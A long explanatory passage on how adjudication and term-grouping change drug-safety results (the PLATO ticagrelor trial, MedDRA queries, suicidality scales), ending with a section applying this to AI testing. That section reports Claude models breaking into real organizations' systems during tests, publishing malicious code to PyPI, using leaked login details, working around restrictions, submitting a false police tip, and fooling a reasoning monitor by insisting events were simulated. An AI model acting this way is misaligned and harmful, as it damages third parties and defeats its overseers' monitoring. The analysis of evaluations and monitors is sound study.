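### PLATO: heart attacks that the sites didn't count

In PLATO, the committee's rulings did change the result. AstraZeneca tested its clot-preventing drug ticagrelor (Brilinta) against the older drug clopidogrel in 18,624 patients with a recent heart attack or unstable angina, in 43 countries. Unlike RECORD, PLATO was double-blind. The main outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or a death from vascular causes (those in the heart or blood vessels). After a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% on clopidogrel had had one of these events, a hazard ratio of 0.84 (0.77–0.92).

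A 51-member committee ruled on more than 10,000 events in the PLATO trial, and the table shows how its rulings affected the heart attack counts. The site figures in the first row come from FDA records that Doshi obtained for the *BMJ* and reported in *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (2024). The last two rows come from the PLATO team's own comparison, *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*.

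| Heart attacks | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel |
|---|---|---|
| In the main outcome, by site reports | 504 | 548 |
| In the main outcome, after the committee | 504 | 593 |
| All, by site reports | 580 | 618 |
| All, after the committee | 610 | 689 |

In PLATO's main outcome, the committee added 45 heart attacks to the clopidogrel group and, on balance, none to the ticagrelor group. With about 9,300 patients in each group, that lowers the p-value for heart attacks from about 0.16 to 0.006. The additions were less lopsided when all heart attacks were counted, with 71 on clopidogrel and 30 on ticagrelor. The hazard ratio for all heart attacks was 0.84 (0.75–0.95) by the committee's count and 0.88 (0.78–1.00) by the sites' count, so the PLATO team called the results similar.

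The difference is larger for the main outcome as a whole. *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, 2025) cites an FDA review in which the site reports gave a hazard ratio of 0.92 (p = 0.095). The committee's rulings doubled the apparent benefit, from 8% to 16%, and made it statistically significant.

### Whether the committee corrected the count or tilted it

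A good committee could have this effect, because random mistakes at the sites shrink the gap between two groups and correcting them restores it. The committee also had information that site doctors may have overlooked, because it used blood test results as triggers to look for unreported heart attacks.

But the sites would have had to make many mistakes. The gap between the groups in the main outcome doubled from 44 heart attacks to 89. If the sites made errors at the same rate in both groups, they must have missed about half of the real heart attacks and reported about 255 false ones in each group. Chance could explain part of the shift, which would lower the required error rate.

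The other possibility is that some committee members could tell which drug a patient was taking. Ticagrelor causes more bleeding and breathlessness than clopidogrel, so they might have guessed the drug from a file that mentioned these effects, but nobody has shown that this happened.

Doshi found two more imbalances, both in the rulings on deaths. Seventeen of the committee's 20 unresolved "major" disagreements about the cause of a death were in the clopidogrel group. Even allowing for the higher number of deaths on clopidogrel, chance would produce such an uneven split in only about one in a hundred trials. In six of the 20 cases, the final ruling changed whether the death counted toward the main outcome, and all six changes favored ticagrelor. Six deaths are too few to matter much among 1,878 main-outcome events, but they are a reason to check the others.

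Serebruany and colleagues checked the others after suing under the Freedom of Information Act for the committee's complete list of rulings. The committee and the sites classified about half of the 10,704 events on the list the same way. The disagreements were nearly balanced overall, with 2,706 in ticagrelor's favor and 2,535 in clopidogrel's, and many concerned the trial's new scale for bleeding. Among the events in the main outcome, however, the committee disagreed with the site 211 times, 139 times in ticagrelor's favor and 72 times in clopidogrel's.

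One estimate puts the odds of such an uneven split in the committee's rulings happening by chance at 1 in 485 trillion, which is far too extreme. If each ruling were equally likely to help either drug, a split this uneven would occur about once in 200,000 trials. But that assumption isn't quite fair to the committee, because a committee that adds events the sites missed will add more to the group that really had more of them.

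Other parts of the analysis are also unreliable, and its raw counts are more useful than its statistics. For heart attacks it gives a ratio of 2.31 with a confidence interval of 2.79 to 43.94, which doesn't contain the ratio. One table lists 118 heart attack rulings that differed from the site's and another lists 664 disagreements of some kind, so it's hard to say how often the sites were wrong.

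Victor Serebruany, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, isn't neutral, because he sued AstraZeneca in 2012 on the US government's behalf, under a law that gives successful whistleblowers a share of any money recovered. But he and his colleagues concede that they have no proof the committee knew which drug each patient was taking. They suggest that it might instead have received thorough files for clopidogrel patients and incomplete ones for ticagrelor patients. A blinded committee could then have biased the result without knowing it.

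In AstraZeneca's PLATO trial, which compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel, the committee reviewed every event that a site flagged and every patient who had heart surgery. If it spotted an unreported event, the sponsor or a contractor had to ask the site to register it, and the event could go uncounted if the site doctor disagreed. AstraZeneca's own staff monitored the sites in most countries. Ticagrelor did worse than clopidogrel in the four countries that only outside contractors monitored (Georgia, Israel, Russia and the United States). AstraZeneca attributed the American result to the high doses of aspirin that doctors there prescribed.

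### What the PLATO team and the regulators answered

The best argument for PLATO's result is that deaths from any cause were also less common on ticagrelor than on clopidogrel, at 4.5% against 5.9%. The committee's rulings couldn't have affected this count. Serebruany and colleagues accept that unfair rulings can't explain the difference.

They question the death records instead. *Verifying Death Reports in the Platelet Inhibition and Patient Outcomes (PLATO) Trial* reports that trial sites confirmed two deaths missing from AstraZeneca's submission and couldn't confirm four that were in it. But the check covered only about 50 of more than 900 deaths, at sites that had agreed to help. Doshi found that the 2009 article on PLATO left out 45 deaths that the researchers discovered after the patients withdrew consent. The article should have included them, but the gap between the groups was more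 than 100 deaths, so these 45 couldn't have closed it.

Lars Wallentin and Robert Harrington, who chaired the trial, have accused their critics of cherry-picking and "bad science". Neither they nor the committee's two chairs replied to Doshi. One of those chairs was Mahaffey, who also led the re-adjudication of RECORD. AstraZeneca told Doshi it had "nothing to add" to its 2014 statement.

Regulators have sided with the company. BioCentury's *PLATOnic Dialog* (2010) reports that Europe authorized ticagrelor in December 2010, a week before the FDA asked for more analyses of PLATO. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, called the company's new submission the least complete he had seen and recommended against approval. His superiors overruled him, and the FDA approved the drug on 20 July 2011. The US Department of Justice opened an investigation in October 2013 and closed it in August 2014.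 It later told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit".

Doshi's article in December 2024 reopened the argument, but regulators did not reopen their files. Two Swedish health economists replied in January 2025 that natural experiments support ticagrelor's benefit in ordinary practice (Uppsala University, *Natural experimental evidence supports the real-world effectiveness of ticagrelor*, 2025). This evidence doesn't depend on PLATO's committee. But Watanabe, Aikawa and colleagues point out in *Ticagrelor Paradox* (2025) that later studies have failed to reproduce the benefit PLATO reported. Eric Bates, a co-author of the American treatment guidelines, sees no reason to challenge PLATO and thinks ticagrelor now has less room to improve outcomes because care has improved since the trial.

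In June 2025 the *BMJ* published a second investigation. It was about laboratory studies of ticagrelor's effect on platelets, the blood cells that form clots, and not about the committee. AstraZeneca responded that it was "confident in the integrity of the trials", according to Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca faces new allegations over trial data for blood thinner Brilinta*.

The US label still describes ticagrelor as "superior to clopidogrel" for at least the first 12 months (Cardinal Health's *BRILINTA (ticagrelor) tablets, for oral use*, March 2026 version). The FDA approved a label change on 7 May 2026, but its *Supplement Approval* shows that the change concerned only an interaction with a cholesterol drug.

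### How often a committee changes the answer

Committees change many individual labels but seldom change a trial's conclusion. In a trial of 4,011 stroke patients, *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* compared the judgments of site doctors, who knew which treatment each patient had received, with those of adjudicators, who didn't. The adjudicators rejected only 29 of 1,473 serious events (2%). They agreed with the site doctors on whether the treatment had caused an event in only 808 of 1,452 cases (56%, kappa 0.31), but the trial's safety results stayed the same.

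*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* compared results based on committee decisions with results based on site doctors' reports across many trials. The two methods gave similar estimates of the effect on cardiovascular death. Their estimates differed more for hospital stays caused by heart failure, which is harder to diagnose, but the differences were usually small. The difference mattered in one trial, PARAGON-HF, where the result was borderline by the committee's count but showed a statistically significant benefit by the site doctors' count. Experts who later judged the cases again by looser criteria also found a benefit.

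The committee in that trial made the drug look worse, while the one in PLATO made its drug look better. Strict committees reject true events when the paperwork is thin, but they also remove false ones. A committee that actively looks for cases can add true events. *Central Adjudication Identified Additional and Prognostically Important Myocardial Infarctions* (2019) reports that the committee in a trial of the clot-preventing drug cangrelor found heart attacks that the sites had missed and that mattered for the patients' later health.

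None of these studies reports how often committees reverse a trial's conclusion. Committee rulings changed whether the result was statistically significant in PLATO and PARAGON-HF, but not in RECORD or the stroke trial. These four trials can't show the overall rate, because researchers look hardest at trials whose results are in dispute. Rulings seem to change significance mainly when the result was already close to the threshold.

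A better estimate would require trials to publish both counts, and many don't. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that site doctors and central reviewers differed slightly on how long a drug kept cancer from getting worse, with no detectable difference on how often tumors shrank. But only about half of the reports that described using both kinds of assessment gave both results.

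## Regrouping terms and measuring harms directly

A committee can review a few thousand suspected heart attacks, but sponsors don't convene one for every case of insomnia or restlessness, so most adverse events reach the safety table under whatever term the coder chose. Analysts can partly correct for this by counting related terms together, and outside researchers can recode the events if they can get the investigators' original wording. For a few harms, trial staff can avoid the problem by asking every patient the same questions from the start.

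### One query in three versions

The oldest ready-made groupings are the Standardised MedDRA Queries (SMQs). Each lists preferred terms, from any part of the dictionary, that may point to one medical condition. SMQs originated in a May 2002 meeting, according to *Development and Rational Use of Standardised MedDRA Queries (SMQs)* (2016), published by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). CIOMS set up a working group that included seven regulators and seven drug companies. MedDRA 27.1 has 110 SMQs, according to *Utilization of Adverse Event Groupings in Clinical Trial Safety Assessment*, a draft white paper from PHUSE, an association of clinical data specialists.

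The SMQ for acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas, has three versions. The narrow version contains terms that almost always mean the disease, such as "Pancreatitis acute" and "Pancreatitis haemorrhagic". The broad version adds terms for findings that often have other causes, including "Nausea" and "Lipase increased" (lipase is an enzyme that leaks from a damaged pancreas). The algorithmic version counts patients who have a narrow term, or both an abnormal laboratory result and a symptom from the broad list.

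In an invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group, the three versions might give these counts:

| Version of the query | Drug | Placebo | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8 | 1 | 8.0 | 0.04 |
| Algorithmic | 13 | 3 | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| Broad | 120 | 108 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The broad SMQ search finds the most cases but hides the difference between the groups, because it adds about a hundred people to each who mostly just felt sick. It is still useful for deciding whose records to read. CIOMS recommends an SMQ search only as a first step before reviewing the cases.

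*Patterns of use and impact of standardised MedDRA query analyses* (Chang, Mahmood and colleagues, 2017) examined the FDA's published reviews of 184 applications approved between 2006 and 2015. Only 40% of the 1,188 searches that found cases on the drug came with any mention that someone had checked the individual cases. Even algorithmic searches need this check because they ignore timing, so a rash and wheezing hundreds of days apart can together count as a possible severe allergic reaction.

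### The FDA's own lists

SMQs mostly cover serious reactions, so they are little help with a complaint like insomnia. Staff at the FDA's Office of New Drugs (OND) therefore wrote 104 groupings, which they called FDA Medical Queries until January 2025 and now call OND Custom Medical Queries. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) describes how the staff searched more than 38,000 drug labels by computer for the most common reactions. Reviewers then sorted terms from over 5,000 trials into narrow and broad lists, and kept the misspellings that companies had submitted.

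Lists of related terms can bring together reports of fatigue, lethargy and listlessness. MedDRA puts these terms in three different system organ classes, so even a table of class totals would count them separately.

The lists can also group mild events with severe ones. The narrow list for depression includes "Major depression" and "Depression suicidal", while the broad list runs from "Crying" and "Apathy" to "Suicidal ideation" and "Suicide attempt". A reader who saw only the broad total couldn't tell suicide attempts from crying. This is less dangerous than "emotional lability" was, because the individual terms remain in the data and a separate query covers self-harm. Proestel and colleagues also expect reviewers to look at the separate terms when a query shows a difference.

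The FDA's pancreatitis query includes cases that the investigator blamed on alcohol, an obstruction or a virus, which the SMQ leaves out. Including them seems better, because the investigator may be wrong about the cause. A new drug may also trigger pancreatitis in a patient already at risk from heavy drinking.

Four of the queries use laboratory results as well as coded terms. *Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries (OCMQs) for Safety Signal Detection* (Jeng, 2026) gives the rules for muscle injury. A patient qualifies with any narrow term, or with a blood level of creatine phosphokinase, an enzyme from damaged muscle, above five times the normal limit. The blood level does not count if it was already high before treatment or if the pattern suggests that the enzyme came from the heart. Muscle pain, weakness and dark urine within seven days of each other also qualify. The blood test can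 therefore reveal an injury that no investigator reported.

Since 13 June 2025, FDA policy has been to apply the whole set to every application for a drug with a new active ingredient and every original application for a biological product, according to FDA's *Good Review Practices* (2025). Companies needn't use the lists in their own analyses, and FDA reviewers can adjust a query or add other groupings.

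The current version, 4.1, came out on 29 April 2026. But Jeng notes that version 4.0 covered terms only up to MedDRA 27.0, which dates from March 2024, and that the pace of updates depends on the agency's resources. Any preferred term newer than the lists is missing from all of them until a reviewer adds it.

The FDA's data scientists present the results in standard safety tables, which the agency revised on the same day in June 2025. The set now has 60 tables and 22 figures. The tables no longer show whether the investigator thought the drug had caused an event, as the FDA's Nhi Beasley explains in *Office of New Drugs Standard Safety Tables & Figures*. In the 2001 article on Study 329, such judgments made paroxetine look safer than it was.

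These tables, too, are optional for companies. FDA's *Standard Safety Tables and Figures (ST&Fs)* says they are meant to display data consistently, not to interpret them. So for a new drug, the company no longer controls how adverse events are grouped for FDA reviewers, but it can still choose how they are grouped in the journal articles doctors read.

### Models that use neighboring terms

Adding up terms treats them all as one harm. Statisticians can instead use a hierarchical model, which estimates a separate ratio for each term but pulls it toward the average of the related terms. They call this borrowing strength.

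In the earlier example of agitation split across five terms, restlessness affected 5 of 200 patients on the drug and 2 of 200 on placebo, a ratio of 2.5. Suppose toothache had the same counts. Neither result is strong evidence of harm by itself. But the other four agitation terms were also more common on the drug, with an average ratio of about 2.4, while other dental complaints were equally common in both groups.

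The model works with logarithms of the ratios and gives each term's own result this weight:

weight = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance that chance adds to the term's result, and τ² is the true variance among related terms. For 5 cases against 2, σ² is about 1/5 + 1/2 = 0.7. If τ² is 0.16, the term's own result gets a weight of 0.19 and the average of its neighbors gets 0.81:

- restlessness: 2.5^0.19 × 2.4^0.81 ≈ 2.4
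- toothache: 2.5^0.19 × 1^0.81 ≈ 1.2

The counts are identical, but the model keeps the ratio for restlessness and largely discounts the one for toothache.

The same arithmetic can hide a harm that appears under only one term. If 6 suicide attempts occur on the drug and 1 on placebo, and the related terms show no difference, the weight falls to 0.12 and the ratio shrinks from 6 to about 1.2. The result therefore depends heavily on which terms the analyst treats as related. MedDRA's hierarchy is an imperfect guide here, since it puts abnormal liver tests and hepatitis in different classes.

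Vandenhende and colleagues, who grouped terms by similarity of meaning, use a simpler method. They divide the observed cases of each term by the number expected if every treatment group had the same rate, after adding a small constant to both numbers so that rare events don't produce extreme ratios. They then average the ratios in each cluster, giving less weight to terms with high ratios. If two terms have equal numbers of cases but ratios of 2 and 1, the term with the higher ratio gets a quarter of the other's weight, and the average is about 1.2. Dividing the total observed cases by the total expected cases gives 1.33. The method can therefore understate the harm in a cluster where one term has a higher ratio than the rest.

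### Letting outsiders recode

Queries and models both start from the preferred term. If a coder files a suicide attempt under "emotional lability", a self-harm query will miss it unless its list includes that vague term. Recoding from the verbatim term can correct the error.

To regroup terms, an outsider needs a line of data for each event that gives the patient's ID number, the treatment, the investigator's words and the coder's term. The ID number prevents a patient with several related events from being counted more than once.

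The FDA publishes its query lists, and PHUSE asks companies to give regulators the complete list of terms in any query they write themselves. Anyone with patient-level data could run the FDA's queries, but outsiders usually lack that data. In Study 329, the event listings were enough to recode every patient's events, while the reanalysts managed to read only a third of the case report forms. Publishing such listings would probably provide most of the benefit for a small part of the work.

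Privacy is an obstacle because an investigator's note that a patient fell from a church roof could identify her to anyone in the town. But a sponsor can delete the mention of the church and still report that she fell.

### Asking every patient about suicide

Nobody can recode what nobody wrote down, so after the 2004 review the Columbia group wanted trial staff to ask patients directly. Institute of Medicine's *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010), the summary of a workshop on suicidality in drug trials, describes the result, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). The interview typically takes a few minutes. It grades suicidal thoughts in five steps:

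1. a wish to be dead
2. thoughts of killing oneself, without a method, intent or plan
3. thoughts that include a method, but no intent or plan
4. thoughts with some intent to act, but no plan
5. thoughts with both intent and a plan

The interviewer separately records attempts, attempts that the patient or someone else stopped, other preparations, and self-injury without suicidal intent. In the 2004 review, by contrast, C-CASA had a single category for all suicidal thoughts.

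With the scale, events are labeled while somebody can still ask patients what they meant. It also reduces the concern that patients on a drug talk and report more. Kelly Posner of the Columbia group acknowledged at the workshop that this could have biased the 2004 data. Thomas Laughren of the FDA doubted that it explained the finding, because talkativeness should raise reports at every age, and the excess in the FDA's trials shrank as patients got older.

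In September 2010 the FDA issued draft guidance on assessing suicidality during trials, and in August 2012 it revised the draft to use 11 categories that closely follow the C-SSRS.

Sheehan, Giddens and Sheehan (2014) argue that these categories leave large gaps. They consider five features that a patient may have: passive thoughts of being dead, active thoughts of suicide, a method, an intent and a plan. These features can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and the FDA's categories for thoughts match only six of them, including the one in which the patient has none of the five. A patient with a detailed plan but no present intent fits no category, because the FDA assumes in its guidance that a plan includes intent.

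One study tested whether the gaps in the FDA's categories matter, using the records of a woman who had logged each of her suicidal episodes for nine months. The categories fitted about 80% of the 21,210 episodes, but the 4,256 that didn't fit were longer and took up nearly 60% of the time she spent in a suicidal state. In a separate study comparing scales, 67% to 80% of patients had combinations outside the FDA's categories when assessed with two rival scales.

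These percentages exaggerate the practical loss. One of the rival instruments is David Sheehan's, and he holds its copyright. Both instruments were designed to record all 32 combinations, so they were bound to find some that the FDA's categories lack. A patient with no exact match can still be counted. For example, someone with both passive and active thoughts can go under active thoughts. The records also come from only one woman, so they are weak evidence about other people.

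Some of their objections to the wording are harder to dismiss. The guidance defines a suicide attempt as potentially self-injurious behavior. A small boy who eats an ordinary apple because his brother told him it was poisoned, expecting to sleep forever, has therefore not made an attempt, although he meant to. The category for preparations refers to "imminent" suicidal behavior without defining the word, so one interviewer might count a gun bought last year and another might not. These ambiguities matter because, in David Sheehan's experience, companies and trial sites settle disputes over ratings by the exact wording of the guidance.

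The gaps would distort the comparison with placebo mainly if a drug changed the kind of suicidal thoughts patients had. Some patients told Sheehan and colleagues that their thoughts became more urgent and impulsive on antidepressants, and the categories don't record impulsiveness. These reports are anecdotal, but if the pattern is real, the scale would miss that change.

### Choosing after seeing the data

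In the invented pancreatitis trial, the company and a lawyer suing it could report different results from the same codes. The company could report the broad query, 120 against 108, and truthfully write that a standard search found no significant difference. The lawyer could report the narrow query, 8 against 1, and leave out the other versions.

Anyone who writes a new list faces similar choices. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* describes software that chose 49 preferred terms for depression, only 25 of which were among the 69 on the FDA's list. Either list could reasonably define depression, but the two would often give different counts.

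Companies and reviewers have plenty of room to choose search terms. In Chang and colleagues' sample, 728 searches used SMQs that offered both a narrow and a broad list. Analysts used only the narrow list in 39% of these, only the broad list in 9% and both in 14%. The FDA's documents didn't make the choice clear for the remaining 38%. More worryingly, someone had changed the list of terms in 72 of all 1,350 searches. Companies made more than 70% of those changes, and about half of the altered lists had lost terms. These figures show how easily someone could steer a result, but not that anyone did, since there can be good reasons to remove a term and a narrow list often gives the more accurate ratio.

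The obvious defense is to choose which terms to group before anyone knows who took the drug. PHUSE advises companies to define their own queries in advance and warns against removing terms that seem unrelated. Under MedDRA's rules, an altered SMQ may no longer be called an SMQ. In a webinar, FDA (2024) told sponsors to set clear case definitions and plan their safety analyses ahead of time. The FDA's own lists help because they exist before the trial's results. But a reviewer who adjusts a query after seeing the counts has the same freedom as a company, so the review should keep the original count.

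Deciding in advance which terms to group works less well for unexpected harms, because nobody writes a query for them. A team that notices a new harm has to define it from the data, and can only disclose this and test the definition in the next trial.

Staff have to choose a rating scale before the trial begins, but an analyst can still decide afterwards what to count. The result may depend on whether the total includes every wish to be dead, only thoughts with intent, or only acts. The FDA handled this well in its 2004 review by choosing the main outcome and the worst-case version in advance and reporting both.

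### Whether a remedy has caught a missed harm

There is little evidence that groupings catch harms that would otherwise go unnoticed. In the largest test, which was the FDA's own, Proestel and colleagues ran the queries on 459 late-stage trials and checked drugs whose labels already listed the reaction in question. A query passed if the reaction was more common on those drugs than in the control groups, by any margin. The pass rate was 93% for the narrow queries, 94% for the broad ones and 75% (three out of four) for the algorithmic ones.

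That standard is easy to meet, since about half of a set of useless queries would meet it by chance. The result shows that the lists mostly measure what their names suggest, but not that they work better than single terms, a comparison Proestel and colleagues leave to future work. They write that the queries have improved the agency's ability to detect signals, but they name no drug as an example. Jeng illustrates the benefit with a chart in which an excess of anxiety appears only after related terms are combined, but the drug is identified only as "Drug X".

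Chang and colleagues judged that 227 searches, in 73 of the 184 applications, had directly affected a label or led the FDA to require further study. But reviewers often had other evidence, such as laboratory results or counts at other levels of MedDRA, so they might have found the harms anyway. The sample also leaves out drugs that the FDA rejected.

Paroxetine in 2003 is still the clearest case of finding a harm that coding had hidden. The discovery began with an FDA reviewer's doubts about the term "emotional lability" rather than with a standard query.

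The FDA could test its lists properly with data it already has. For drugs that received a new warning years after approval, it could apply the lists to the original trials and compare the grouped counts with the counts for single terms. If the grouped counts showed the harm and the single terms didn't, the agency would know how much earlier it could have warned people.

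## Who labels a test result dangerous in AI development

Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous behavior, much as drug companies run the trials of their own drugs. The AI companies' staff also label most of the results. The tests check, for example, whether a model will help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer system to finish a task. A mild label can hide a bad result in these tests too, as "emotional lability" hid suicide attempts.

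### From transcript to ruling

The transcript of a test run records what the model wrote and did. For many models, this includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Software saves the transcript automatically, whereas an investigator in a drug trial may never write down a patient's complaint. However, there are far too many transcripts for people to read.

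| Step | Drug trial | AI test | Who decides in the AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Verbatim term | Transcript | Software saves it, but staff choose which tests to run |
| Label for one case | Preferred term | Grade, such as "harmful" or "not harmful" | Often another model, following instructions from the developer's staff |
| Group of cases | System organ class | Behavior category, such as "recklessness" | The developer's staff |
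| Final ruling | Warning on the drug's label | Whether the model has reached a capability threshold | The developer's managers |

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards. AI differs most from medicine in the last row. The FDA can order a boxed warning that a drug company doesn't want, but an AI developer decides whether its own model has reached a threshold.

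Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a broader ruling of this kind for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. They also said that one of the company's capability thresholds had not yet been reached. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

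Anthropic (2025) uses "sabotage" for harmful actions that come largely from the model itself. This excludes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), test-hardcoding (writing code that passes a test without doing the work), and harm that people cause by misusing the model. The definition is sensible for a report on catastrophes, but a reader could easily take the report's conclusion of "very low" risk as a judgment on misbehavior in general.

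The same thing happened in February 2026, when Anthropic argued in a new report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a catastrophe. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) highlighted a different finding, that in some tests Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help toward chemical weapons. Both can be true because Anthropic's conclusion was mostly about what the models do without a malicious user.

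### From "operational failures" to "misaligned"

Anthropic later changed one of its own labels to a less favorable one. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open.

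Anthropic at first said that the incidents were closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet was a simulation, and the company took these statements as sincere. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and judged the behavior misaligned, meaning that the models themselves had acted wrongly. It named two faults: "biased reasoning", which meant reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and "recklessness", which meant pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

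In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, eventually registered an account with a disposable email address, and published the code. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new software for threats. One of the machines leaked login details, which the model used to get into that firm's live database.

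Anthropic's staff then tested whether the model could have known that the system was real. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run by itself, and the copies labeled 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only three pieces that way, about 1%. It had described 72% as part of a simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

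This comes close to blinded reclassification. The staff separated each event from the account that had already labeled it, then had it rated again. The new raters were copies of the model under investigation, so they weren't independent, but that makes the gap between the original and new labels more telling, since the same model could recognize the evidence when nothing was at stake.

Other tests supported the word "recklessness". The staff replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding clues that the internet was real. The clues raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the code by its original route.

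Changing the label from "operational failure" to "misaligned" moved the blame from a partner's network settings to the product that Anthropic sells. The new label therefore went against the company's interest, and the company took six weeks to adopt it.

Anthropic also had reasons not to defend the milder label. It had signed an agreement giving METR wide access to the transcripts and to employees, so an outsider would probably have challenged that label. It also softened the new label by writing that the behavior was not a new kind of misalignment and was unlikely to arise in ordinary use. The claim about ordinary use is a prediction, and Anthropic admits that its tests before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

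### Models that grade models

Language models did much of the labeling behind these percentages. Anthropic's staff wrote the grading instructions and read the outputs that the graders flagged, but couldn't check everything. They trust comparisons between two conditions more than any single rate. This is sensible because, as in drug trials, equal error rates in both groups usually shrink a difference without reversing it.

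Mistakes may not be equal, though, because what a grader reads can mislead it. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads models' reasoning after the fact and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The FDA's raters had a similar problem in 2004 with narratives that still contained the conclusion, but in an AI test the subject writes part of the narrative.

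Safeguards that judge actions as they happen may do better. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch these behaviors. A grader can also be at fault when no one has misled it. Anthropic's case studies of models acting against their users' instructions include an agent that mislabels a transcript.

Someone has to find a test result before anyone can grade it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and missed a set that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while gathering files for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged for signs of internet access.

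That search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". This wording leaves out less severe cases, so readers can't tell how many there were.

### How the count changes the rate

Anthropic counted four incidents, but one of them consisted of four separate runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. By runs, the total is seven. Dividing by different numbers from the same September report changes the picture far more:

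| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the four incidents (7) | 481 million transcripts in the wide search | 1 in 69 million |
| Runs in the first three incidents (6) | 141,000 transcripts in the first search | 1 in 23,500 |
| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 | Replays of a rebuilt version of the test | About 80% |

None of the three rates is a good estimate of how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance. The first is too low because the wide search included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, which is like dividing a drug's side effects by everyone in town instead of everyone who took it. The 80% is too high because the staff modeled the test on a situation in which this model had already failed. Newer models took such actions in roughly 30% of replays.

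An outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Mythos 5 and deliberately left the internet connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took "unsanctioned actions" affecting real people or organizations in nine of the runs, or 21%. The model had the opportunity to do so in every run, so this denominator is closer to the right one, and the figure is comparable to a side effect rate among patients who took the drug. But it covers only one model in one kind of exercise, with the model's usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

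The choice of category also matters within a single experiment. After being told unambiguously that the target was live, Mythos 5 uploaded its code by the original route in 0% of replays, but in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the upload instead. A category called "attacks a real target" gives 0%, and one called "keeps pursuing the plan" gives 22%. Anthropic reported both figures. The first is closer to the harm that people care about, but the second also belongs in the results because this model had already shown that it could mistake the real internet for a simulation.

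Rates can also look small because of the unit. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists what the company's monitoring found. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

| Behavior | Share |
|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Giving a helper agent extra permissions | Under 0.01% |
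| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% |
| Unauthorized data transfer | Under 0.0002% |
| Destructive actions, in a test that supplied the start of the model's reply | 18–25% |

The first four rows add up to at most about 0.02%, so any splitting there hides little. Counting by completion hides more. A completion is one piece of output from the model, and a long run can contain thousands. The Mythos 5 break-in took 1,881 actions. If a model got around a restriction in 0.01% of completions, independently each time, a run of that length would include at least one such case 17% of the time. The true share should be lower, because misbehavior probably clusters in a few runs and 0.01% is an upper limit, but a rate reported as under 0.01% of completions could still mean misbehavior in up to about one in six runs of that length.

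The last row instead measures what the model does when testers have already started it on a course of action. Neither kind of figure can replace the other, and a reader who sees only one will get a very different impression of the model.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

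Two days after that, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts such cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching webpages

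Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins. The police disagreed. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports their complaint that the company had not informed them for months. They told the press that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

The impact was indeed small, but that was because the tip was marked as spam, which Anthropic had no control over. Drug trials count an event as serious if it endangered the patient, and by that standard the label for a false lead in a murder inquiry should reflect the harm it could have done as well as the harm it did. The police, however, objected to the delay, and the severity of the event has no bearing on that.

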